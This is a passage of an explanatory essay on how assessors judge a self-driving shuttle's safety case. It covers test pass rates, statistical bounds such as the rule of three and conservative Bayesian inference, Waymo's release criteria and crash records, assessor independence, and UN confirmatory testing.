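Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, many of which interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that none definitively harmed anyone, but a vehicle that avoids a collision by stopping in front of a fire engine may put people elsewhere at risk. Eleven of the incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the district also has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls, so the count alone doesn't show that robotaxis are especially dangerous there.

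An average can also go out of date. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a vehicle with a proven advantage over human drivers could lose that advantage through one bad software update.

Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. For example, a vehicle might have to pose less overall risk than human drivers, limit the risk it poses to particular groups, and obey traffic law. Koopman (2024) calls being better than a human driver on balance "only a starting point".

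In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) say that the choice between overall statistics and standards for single events is a false one, and that Waymo has long used both. This answers the charge that developers look only at an average, and it brings the two sides closer than their language suggests. But it leaves open what to do when the measures conflict, as they do in both difficult cases.

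Constraints resolve such conflicts more clearly, because breaking one is enough to stop a release. But someone has to choose each limit, and a long list of strict limits could keep a life-saving vehicle off the road. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce net safety. Their case against using an average alone still seems convincing, since an assessor can require a good average and also set limits for particular groups and kinds of failure. It is less clear how much overall safety people should give up to meet those limits.

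### Eight failures with cyclists at roundabouts

The same problem can occur in the shuttle's test results. Suppose 40 of its 4,000 scenarios involved cyclists at roundabouts, and all eight failures occurred in those 40.

| Tests | Passed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 3,992 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Cyclists at roundabouts | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Everything else | 3,960 | 0 | 0% |

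The developer's list of 60 boxes has no separate entry for roundabouts, which are included under crossroads. If the box for cyclists at crossroads holds 70 scenarios, its failure rate is 11%. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how badly the shuttle does at roundabouts. The assessor should therefore look at what the failed runs have in common, including features that the list leaves out.

Failures can cluster by chance. If eight failures were spread at random over a hundred groups of 40 tests, two or more would land in the same group about a quarter of the time. But the chance that all eight would land in one particular group is less than one in a million billion. An assessor who saw this could be more confident that the group has a problem than about its failure rate, which, with only 40 tests, could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

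The assessor can use the road trial to check how much this matters. Suppose the shuttle met a cyclist at a roundabout 100 times in 60,000 km, or about 1,670 times per million kilometres. If it failed 20% of these encounters, it would fail about 330 times per million kilometres. The developer's claim of less than one injury per million kilometres would then hold only if fewer than one in 330 of these failures injured the cyclist, even if the shuttle injured no one elsewhere.

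At that rate, the trial should also have included about 20 failures, so the assessor should check how often the supervisor stepped in. If the logs show around 20 interventions at roundabouts, the test results look realistic and the lack of injuries is largely due to the supervisor. If the logs show none, and the recordings confirm that the shuttle behaved well, the simulated cyclists may have been unusually difficult or the simulator may be wrong.

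Cyclists would bear nearly all of this risk, whatever the overall rate. The developer could repair the fault and test the shuttle on new variants, or choose a route without roundabouts. Until the developer does one of these, the assessor shouldn't accept the shuttle for this route because of a 99.8% pass rate.

### How Waymo decides on a release

A developer can reduce arguments about results by setting its release criteria before the tests begin. Otherwise it is easy to look at a 99.8% pass rate and decide that 99.5% was always the target. Favarò and colleagues give a detailed account of how Waymo does this for driverless taxis. It uses twelve criteria, which cover:

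- system safety, cybersecurity, and checking that the vehicle meets its requirements;
- avoiding collisions that others start, and the predicted rate of collisions;
- blocking traffic, obeying traffic rules, and behaviour near vulnerable road users;
- situations that could cause severe injuries;
- software bugs, risk management, and monitoring vehicles in service.

Some of these measure how well the vehicle drives. Waymo judges collision avoidance by comparing the vehicle with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It groups the scenarios and sets a minimum score for each group. This could have exposed the shuttle's trouble with cyclists if one group had contained roundabouts. Waymo also predicts collisions per million miles at each severity level and compares these rates with an adjusted human benchmark. Finally, it considers how often it still discovers new situations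 that could cause severe injuries.

Other criteria concern the company's work. Under risk management, for example, staff have to track any risk that remains above "very low" and get it reviewed and approved. This is useful evidence that people are looking for problems, but completing a process on time doesn't show that the vehicle is safe.

At Waymo, the person responsible for each method recommends targets and reports the results, a committee of senior leaders reviews them and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up all the risks into one number, so Waymo combines the results by judgement. No criterion automatically takes priority, although a single event has blocked a deployment.

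The board can also approve a release with limits. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or allow fewer miles in a city where the vehicle's performance is less certain. A mileage cap limits how many people a hidden fault could injure before someone notices it. It doesn't make each mile safer, so a cyclist who meets one of the vehicles faces the same risk as they would without the cap.

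### What outsiders can check

Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria but not the targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, and Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. This lack of agreement is a fair reason not to present one company's targets as an industry standard, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish its own. Favarò and colleagues do refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets.

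Outsiders can therefore check whether the list of criteria has obvious gaps and whether the published methods make sense. They can't tell from the account of the criteria alone how close a particular release came to missing a target or how the board weighed a bad result against good ones. The reviewers Favarò and colleagues call independent also work inside the company.

Public crash reports help only partly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, note that the reports companies file with the US road safety agency lack measures of exposure such as miles driven. An assessor can count the crashes but needs mileage from another source, usually the company, to calculate a crash rate.

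An assessor with access to the shuttle's safety case should ask for the criteria and the dates the developer set them, the results for each group of tests and road users, and the reasons for accepting any result that missed its target. If the developer set a minimum pass rate for cyclists and later dropped it, that matters more than the 99.8%.

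## What test results show about the rate of harm

The shuttle's developer claims fewer than one injury per million kilometres, and its road trial covered 60,000 km without an injury. A shuttle that averaged one injury per million kilometres would complete such a trial without an injury about 94% of the time. One that averaged ten would do so about 55% of the time, so the trial does little to distinguish a shuttle that meets the claim from one that injures people at ten times the claimed limit.

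### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the shuttle has the same small chance p of injuring someone in every kilometre, whatever happened in the kilometres before. The calculation is then the same as for a rare type of encounter that never turns up in the recordings. The chance of n clean kilometres in a row is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 60,000 kilometres without an injury, the bound is 50 injuries per million kilometres. The average driver in the shuttle's town injures two people per million kilometres, so the trial rules out only injury rates at least 25 times as high.

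As with the unseen types, the 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that the shuttle's rate of harm is below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely a rate that low was before the trial began.

To support the developer's actual claim in this way, the shuttle would need 3 million clean kilometres. At 240 km a day, that would take one shuttle 34 years, or ten shuttles nearly three and a half. The University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), by a safety director at Bosch, gives a similar example from German crash statistics. Showing that a vehicle averages 3.85 million km between collisions takes 11.6 million km of driving without a collision. The developer has to start again after every change to the software or its environment.

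The required distance also depends on the confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. Supporting the shuttle's claim takes 1.1 million clean kilometres at 67% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. Two developers could therefore both report that they had "statistically demonstrated" the same rate after very different amounts of driving.

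If the developer decides before the test to allow one injury, it needs about 4.7 million km instead of 3 million. It can't plan for 3 million km and then extend the test to 4.7 million after an injury, because a shuttle exactly at the limit would have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would be about 7.6% instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, which let the developer check the results continuously, but these rarely reduce the minimum distance unless the developer accepts a high risk of failing a good system.

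The calculation assumes that every kilometre is equally dangerous, so a summer trial can't support a bound for winter. The shuttle also had a supervisor on board during its trial, so even the weak bound of 50 injuries per million kilometres applies only to the shuttle and supervisor together.

The same rule works for scenario tests, with runs in place of kilometres. Dividing 4,000 scenarios evenly among 60 boxes gives each box about 67 runs. If the runs in a box are independent and the shuttle passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3/67, or 4.5%. With dozens of boxes, the shuttle will pass every run in some of them by luck. If it really failed 4.5% of the time in each of 57 boxes, two or three of them would probably still show no failures.

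Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on how often the shuttle meets that kind of situation and what a failure does. The number of clean runs a box needs is roughly

3 × (encounters per million km) × (chance that a failure injures) / (injuries allowed per million km)

The shuttle meets lorries at the three untested junctions 500 times per million kilometres. If every failure injured someone and the developer allowed 0.1 injuries per million kilometres from this source, it would need 15,000 runs without a failure to show that the shuttle probably meets that limit. Passing the 30 runs that would fill those boxes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. If the developer had evidence that just one failure in 100 caused an injury, 150 runs would be enough.

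### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. It starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

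The table gives the miles needed to answer harder questions at 95% confidence. Its headings give the human rates per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
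| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row needs more driving because the developer has to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%. The third row assumes that the vehicle really is 20% better and gives the developer an 80% chance of proving it. By their calculation, the chance with 5 billion miles would be only 50%. As a vehicle's performance gets closer to that of human drivers, the distance needed to detect a difference grows without limit.

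Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety through test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. For injuries, whether that holds depends on the question being asked. A few million miles would be enough to answer the question in the first row if nobody gets hurt, though they acknowledge that this is a lower limit for a vehicle that performs perfectly. They also treat the human rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

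*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these estimates, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without it, but using it made their 5 billion somewhat too low. A vehicle 20% less deadly than human drivers would cause about 43 deaths in that distance, but one as deadly as human drivers would cause 43 or fewer about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. An exact calculation gives roughly 6 billion miles.

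Engineers had met the same limit in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

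These two NASA researchers also checked whether a developer could avoid the wait by extrapolating from past repairs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the required reliability after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The shuttle's developer might similarly chart a fall in supervisor interventions. Such a trend is useful for planning, but extending it far beyond the data is a poor basis for a safety claim.

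Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a period of safe operation should add to the confidence people already had. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls their conclusion that the flying airliners did before certification added almost nothing to confidence in an accident rate of one per billion hours. He considers their question more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's because nobody puts a vehicle on the road knowing nothing about it.

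### Including what people believed beforehand

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier confidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible injury rate, and the test results raise or lower those probabilities. However, nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might have reasons for being 90% confident that the rate is below one in a million, but no reasons for dividing the other 10% among the higher rates in any particular way. When the trial has few or no failures, such arbitrary details can largely determine the result.

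Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and the method finds the complete prior consistent with it that gives the lowest final confidence. Let θ be the prior confidence that the injury rate per kilometre is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n clean kilometres, that the rate is at most some looser bound p*. The worst-case answer is

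confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all of θ at ε, the highest rate of harm that meets the goal, and the remaining probability just above p*, where the rate barely breaks the bound. These two rates are the hardest to tell apart by driving, so a clean trial adds as little confidence as possible.

For the shuttle, θ is 0.9, the goal is one injury per million kilometres and the bound is one per 100,000. A shuttle at the goal would complete 60,000 kilometres without an injury with probability 0.942, and one at the bound would do so with probability 0.549. The full road trial therefore raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.848 / (0.848 + 0.055), or about 0.94.

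| Confidence before the trial (θ) | After 60,000 clean km | Clean km needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 571,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 327,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 83,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | none |

The rule of three would require 300,000 km for the same bound, so prior confidence can shorten or lengthen the test. Zhao and colleagues found the same with Kalra and Paddock's figures. If people are 90% confident before the test that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

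These results concern a bound ten times looser than the developer's claim. For the claim itself, p* equals ε, so (1 − ε)ⁿ and (1 − p*)ⁿ cancel and the confidence stays at 0.90 however far the shuttle drives. Zhao and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, since the assessor never gave any reason to trust a rate below ε. But a developer who wants high confidence in a rate of one per million therefore has to aim for a considerably lower rate and justify some confidence in having achieved it.

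The trial looks more useful if the assessor asks about the average injury rate instead, because it can rule out a terrible shuttle even though it is poor at distinguishing a good one from a mediocre one. Before any driving, the assessor's 10% doubt could include the possibility that the shuttle injures someone every kilometre. After 60,000 kilometres without an injury, that is practically impossible, and the worst-case average, which uses a different worst-case prior, is about 1.7 injuries per million kilometres.

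### Where the 0.9 comes from

Most of the final 0.94 comes from the 0.9 the assessor started with, so the assessor should examine that starting figure more closely than the 60,000 km driven in the trial. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and proved free of dangerous faults after long use, then reducing it somewhat in case the comparison is poor. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods even if they can't verify the trained driving model.

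This could work for part of the shuttle's risk. Suppose a separate emergency brake without machine learning stops the shuttle for any solid object within five metres. Engineers have decades of experience with such brakes and could estimate their failure rate reasonably well. But the brake doesn't help if the shuttle pulls out too early and a cyclist hits it from the side. Few systems comparable to the trained model have long records, and a developer who names 0.9 may only be reporting its confidence in its own work.

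Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical. They say that no standard method exists for turning expert opinion or experience with earlier systems into a prior, and that small software changes can make that experience unrepresentative. Until such a method exists, they recommend a prior that favours no rate over another, which gives the rule of three again. That seems a sensible default when the assessor's only source for θ is the developer. If the developer offers a detailed argument, the assessor can calculate the result for several values of θ to check how much the decision depends on it. The developer must not count kilometres from the road trial in the formula if it has already used them to justify θ.

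A single accident can undo much of the advantage. In an example with θ = 0.9, Zhao and colleagues calculate the miles needed to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. Their method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

The method also covers a new software version or a new city. Suppose the shuttle's engineers are 80% confident that an update made it no more dangerous. The worst-case confidence in the bound of one injury per 100,000 km then drops from 0.94 to 0.72 before the new version has driven. If they are 99% confident, it drops only to 0.93. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made it dangerous, so more injury-free kilometres with the old version can't rule this case out.

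### Adding up the risk from each kind of situation

The shuttle's scenario tests contain information that a count of kilometres leaves out, but the developer has to convert it into a rate. Betschinske and colleagues summarise a method by de Gelder and colleagues for doing this. The developer lists the scenarios in the ODD, estimates how often each occurs, simulates the system's response, and adds up the expected harm. With a term for situations missing from the list, the calculation is

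injuries per million km = sum over known kinds of (encounters per million km × chance of failure × chance that a failure injures) + (new types per million km × chance that a new type leads to an injury)

Some of the shuttle's invented figures from earlier sections can be used in this formula. The only new assumption is that a failure with a cyclist at a roundabout injures the cyclist 1% of the time.

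| Kind of situation | Encounters per million km | Chance of failure | Chance that a failure injures | Injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at a roundabout | 1,670 | 20% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Plastic bag | 20,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Person lying in the road | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

These three already add up to four injuries per million kilometres, even though the overall pass rate is 99.8%. The weighting also helps the developer decide what to fix first, because repairing the roundabout fault would remove more than 80% of this total, while further work on plastic bags would hardly change it.

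The earlier estimate for unseen types was one every 2,400 km, or about 417 per million kilometres. If 1% of them lead to an injury, that adds 4.2 injuries per million kilometres, about as many as the three known risks combined. If 10% do, it adds 42. Even after the developer has repaired every known fault, whether the shuttle meets its target depends on what percentage of unseen types lead to an injury, which nobody has measured.

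The trial gives only a rough idea of that percentage. It included 25 encounters of a type that occurred just once, and none led to an injury. By the rule of three, the share of such encounters that lead to an injury is probably below 3/25, or 12%, so the data don't exclude the 10% that would make the shuttle unacceptable. Injuries from these encounters alone would exceed the target unless the share were below about one in 400, and showing that would take 1,200 harmless encounters with new types. The developer could stage strange encounters on the test track, but they may differ from those that occur on the road.

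The known terms are also uncertain, because the 20% comes from 40 tests and the 1,670 encounters come from 100 observations. A safe approach is to use an upper bound for each. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of error add up to at most 5%. Doing this for every box gives a very pessimistic total, since the rates are unlikely to all be near their upper bounds at once. Simulator error also affects every term.

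Breaking harm into steps can also reduce the driving needed. If one unnecessary hard stop in 100 throws a passenger to the floor, a limit of one such injury per million kilometres allows 100 unnecessary hard stops per million kilometres. Showing that the shuttle stays below that rate takes 30,000 km without such a stop, instead of 3 million km without an injury. The shuttle's trial was long enough, provided its logs record no unnecessary hard stops. This covers only one hazard, and it depends on the one-in-100 figure being right for this shuttle and its passengers.

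### Ways to estimate rare events sooner

Importance sampling makes rare, dangerous conditions common in the tests and then corrects for it. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = (probability of the condition in real traffic) / (probability of the condition in the tests)

Suppose a child steps out very close to the shuttle in one encounter in 10,000. The developer would probably never see this in 4,000 ordinary simulated encounters. If half the simulated encounters include it, there are 2,000 examples, and each failure among them has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. Twenty such failures then give an estimated rate of (20 × 1/5,000) / 4,000, or one failure per million encounters.

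The correction is exact only if the developer knows how often the condition occurs in real traffic. If children step out ten times as often as the developer assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The method also misses any kind of failure that the chosen test conditions never produce. Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers often use importance sampling in simulation, but found no one who had applied it to road trials. The right weights are hard to calculate because a route has so many properties. Driving the shuttle mostly past the school at closing time would probably reveal more faults per kilometre, but the developer couldn't yet say how many ordinary kilometres each of those was equivalent to.

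Near misses can also help an assessor estimate the collision rate, because they are much more common than collisions. Suppose that over 60,000 km the shuttle logged 1,000 passes within 1.5 m of a pedestrian, 100 within 1 m, and 10 within 0.5 m. The count falls tenfold with each half metre, so extending the pattern to zero suggests one contact in 60,000 km. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, provides better curves for this extrapolation than the tenfold rule.

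According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues used this approach on recordings of ordinary driving. Their estimates of the collision rate agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting collisions would have. But the estimates depended heavily on how they measured a near miss. The York article says other evidence has to support the assumptions behind such estimates.

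The main assumption in estimating the collision rate from near misses is that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a shuttle that sometimes brakes a little late. It fails for a shuttle that usually gives pedestrians plenty of room but doesn't detect one in a costume, because that shuttle may have no near misses before it hits someone. An assessor can accept the estimate for late braking and still ask for separate evidence on missed detections.

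Betschinske and colleagues reviewed these and other methods to see whether they could reduce the distance a developer has to drive. Using automatic emergency braking as their example, they rated ten methods on whether the saving could be calculated, what could make the result invalid, what was still missing, and whether the method worked without access to the system's internals. They call these ratings subjective. They concluded that none of the ten is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that none can entirely replace road testing. Some, including breaking harm into steps, are ready to use in simple cases.

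The benefit of redundant sensors can depend heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. If two separate sensor systems each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. Testing each system to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, far fewer than the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. But if fog blinds both, they may fail together nearly as often as either fails alone. For scenario testing, Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage would let it replace a given distance on the road.

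### What a very long record can show

In the mailing-list exchange with Strigini, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year calculation silly because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that a large fleet changes what people can measure, as a real example now shows.

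Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. A count of 185 is large enough that chance variation in it would only move the reduction to somewhere between about 79% and 85%. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

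Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate is less precise. For the period to March 2026, Waymo's safety data page reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about three crashes instead of 50. Because a count of three could be partly luck, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Waymo puts the reduction at 95% for the longer period to June.

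Even this record is barely long enough to judge the rate of deaths. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A record of that length with no deaths would only just meet the first and easiest of Kalra and Paddock's targets.

Another limit of the comparison is that the figures come from Waymo itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. According to Quartz, analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, so the results don't show how its cars would do on rural roads.

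Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its vehicles are ready. Strigini draws the same distinction in his reply to Jones. Aviation authorities know from the statistics that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but at certification it is hard to tell whether a new type will be like them or will be one of the rare ones whose crashes kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

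The shuttle's assessor has 60,000 km of data with which to answer that question. Waymo's 270 million miles are evidence that a driverless vehicle can be much safer than human drivers in some cities. This might justify a somewhat higher θ if the shuttle's developer can show that its design and methods are similar to Waymo's. Waymo's miles can't be added to the shuttle's, because a different vehicle drove them.

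## What the assessor checks independently

Almost every figure in the shuttle's safety case comes from its developer. The assessor can't repeat 4,000 simulated runs and 60,000 km of driving, so it has to choose what to check and what to take on trust. A check is most useful when its result could realistically differ from the developer's, which depends on how independent the assessor is.

### Four kinds of independence

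An assessor is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on the verdict. Suppose the developer pays an outside company to assess the shuttle and can hire a competitor next time. The company may have its own management, see every record and use its own methods, but it still has a reason to be lenient. If the fee is the same for either verdict, the company earns no more from this contract by passing the shuttle, but it still has an incentive to be lenient so that it gets the next one. It would help more if the town chose the assessor and billed the developer.

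Organisational independence means that nobody responsible for building or selling the system can direct, promote or dismiss the people who assess it. A developer's internal safety team lacks this independence if it reports to the executive in charge of the launch, even if it has secure salaries, full access and its own methods. That executive can shorten the review or move a stubborn reviewer to other work.

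An assessor has independent information only if it can get evidence that the developer didn't select. A public authority with its own budget and staff can lack such evidence if the developer sends it only summaries. The problem may grow if authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A British paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names the possible withholding of information as one difficulty with such approvals.

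Independence of thought means that the assessor reasons from its own assumptions. This is the hardest kind of independence to check, because an assessor who trained at the same companies as the developer's engineers may not notice what they all take for granted. An assessor who uses the developer's simulator may also miss exactly the same faults as the developer, in which case the second check finds nothing new.

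### An assessment step by step

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes a procedure with three parties. The applicant, usually the developer or operator, wants approval to put a vehicle on the road. The authority sets the requirements and decides whether to grant approval. The assessor advises the authority and must be independent of both the authority and the applicant.

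The applicant runs most of the tests, many of them in simulation, and the assessor runs a few with the real vehicle. This division assumes that the applicant won't hand over detailed results or a software model of the vehicle, because these are confidential, and that the assessor can't afford to run every test.

1. The applicant describes the tests. Each description states what the test evaluates, under which conditions, how to measure the outcome and which outcome is acceptable.
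2. The assessor defines the test domain, a broad description of the range of tests it expects for this vehicle and its ODD, and looks for important tests that are missing. If it finds any, it sends the case back and the process starts again.
3. The applicant runs the tests and reports a rating for each: fail, acceptable, fair or good.
4. The assessor picks tests to run itself. It picks a test if the applicant gave no result, if the result looks inconsistent, or as a spot check. If too many results are missing, the vehicle fails.
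5. The assessor compares its results with the applicant's. A worse result counts as a non-conformity, which is a recorded shortcoming that doesn't fail the vehicle by itself. So does a bare "acceptable".
6. The assessor advises the authority. A failed test leads to a negative recommendation or to conditions, such as driving only between sunrise and sunset.

Many small shortcomings can also add up to a failure. In one possible scheme, the vehicle starts with 100 points, loses one to three for each non-conformity, and fails at zero.

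The second step could have revealed several of the shuttle's gaps. An assessor who walked the route might expect tests with cyclists at roundabouts and with snow, neither of which has its own entry among the developer's 60 boxes. It would be sensible to write this description before opening the developer's list, because reading the list first makes it harder to think of situations that are missing from it. De Gelder and Op den Camp also point out that if an important test is missing, the developer may never have designed the vehicle to pass it. The developer may therefore have to change the vehicle as well as add the test.

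An assessor without a test track could instead watch the developer's staff run the chosen tests. That is cheaper, but the assessor should announce the tests only on the day and check that the vehicle is running the software version meant for service.

The paper illustrates the procedure with 14 invented tests, of which the assessor repeats six. Three of the six come out worse than the applicant reported, including one reported pass that was actually a failure. The assessor marks down these three but accepts the eight unchecked results, seven passes and a failure, as reported. This seems too generous, because spot checks are mainly meant to show whether the applicant's results are reliable, and half of those checked were too favourable. A real assessor should find out why before relying on the seven unchecked passes.

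De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open how to ensure that the tests cover the ODD, and how to show that simulations and a few physical tests together give a reliable evaluation. They may also assume more confidentiality than an assessor has to accept. According to Sidley, the draft UN technical regulation lets authorities demand demonstrations, audits or additional testing, so an assessor working under it may not have to rely on a rating alone.

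### Deciding how hard to look

The Independent Safety Assurance (ISA) Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) helps assessors decide how to divide their effort. The group brings together the Institution of Engineering and Technology and three other British professional bodies, but its guidance isn't their official policy.

It recommends matching the review effort to how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. It deliberately leaves out the developer's own risk figure, because that figure will be wrong if the safety case is. The shuttle's developer therefore can't use its claim of less than one injury per million kilometres to justify a light review. Experience can make errors more or less likely, since newcomers make mistakes through unfamiliarity and experienced developers through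 complacency.

The assessor can vary how many strands of the argument it examines and how deeply it examines each one. In a light review of the shuttle's tests, it would check that the results look plausible. In a thorough review, it would also check whether each test is relevant to the claim and how the developer ran it, and would repeat important calculations by a different method. The group considers it typically appropriate to examine every strand for complex, novel or high-risk systems, and a sample of strands for low-risk systems or modest variants of established designs. A shuttle driven by a trained model is new enough for the assessor to examine every strand, though it can still sample the records within each.

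If the developer's argument lacks the detail the assessor needs, the group treats this as a weakness in the safety case, not as a reason to check less thoroughly. The plan should also change as the work goes on. For example, if the shuttle's road trial turns out to be weak evidence, the argument depends more on the simulations, so the assessor should examine them more closely.

The organisation under review may comment on a draft of the assessor's report, but it may not veto the report or require changes. Its deadlines can be harder for the assessor to resist than its comments. Under the guidance, assessors should minimise delay to the project while keeping safety as the top priority, and these aims conflict when the safety case arrives two weeks before the launch. The group suggests setting delivery dates for the documents in advance that leave enough time for review.

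Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) also ties the depth of a review to the risk. Zenzic coordinates British test sites for self-driving vehicles, and its guidance is for the people who review safety cases for trials there. It requires the least for trials in a highly controlled environment with a safety driver in the vehicle, and the most for trials without a conventional safety driver. A trial can progress from the first kind to the second, and the reviewer then has to apply more of the guidance.

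The guidance covers only research trials and explicitly excludes commercial deployment. If the shuttle's file contains a reviewer's approval of its 60,000 km road trial, the reviewer may have correctly judged that the trial was safe with a supervisor on board without judging whether the shuttle could carry passengers without one.

### Confirmatory testing under the UN rules

The new UN rules on automated driving provide for confirmatory tests, which the assessor runs to check the manufacturer's evidence. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, bases the choice of test scenarios on the driving feature, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also draw on the system description, the safety concept and the specific safety claims. It may use simulation if the simulator is suited to the test.

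The scenarios can lie inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. If the shuttle's ODD excludes heavy rain, a test in drizzle shows whether it drives properly, and a test in which the rain slowly reaches the limit shows whether it detects this. A test with a sudden downpour halfway along the route puts the shuttle outside its ODD and shows whether it can stop somewhere safe. A developer who tests only normal service might never run the last two tests.

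SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed further wording in the same month. One proposal would let the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests under an agreed protocol (GlobalAutoRegs). The assessor could also vary the starting conditions and other settings of existing tests, within reason, to check whether the manufacturer's results are representative.

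The other proposal changes "trustworthy" to "accurate", so that confirmatory testing verifies the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that nobody can replicate precisely (GlobalAutoRegs). This aim is narrower, because if the developer correctly reports that the shuttle passed an easy test, repeating the test will confirm that the report is accurate. The assessor then has to deal with easy or missing tests when it reviews the manufacturer's evidence, before confirmatory testing begins.

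The assessor and the manufacturer can also get different results. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor sends any apparent non-conformity to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer finds the same problem, it develops a remedy and provides evidence. If it doesn't, the two discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This is fair because the assessor may have made a mistake. But a shuttle that fails a scenario one time in five will pass a single repeat 80% of the time, so the assessor should ask for many repeats before it dismisses its own result.

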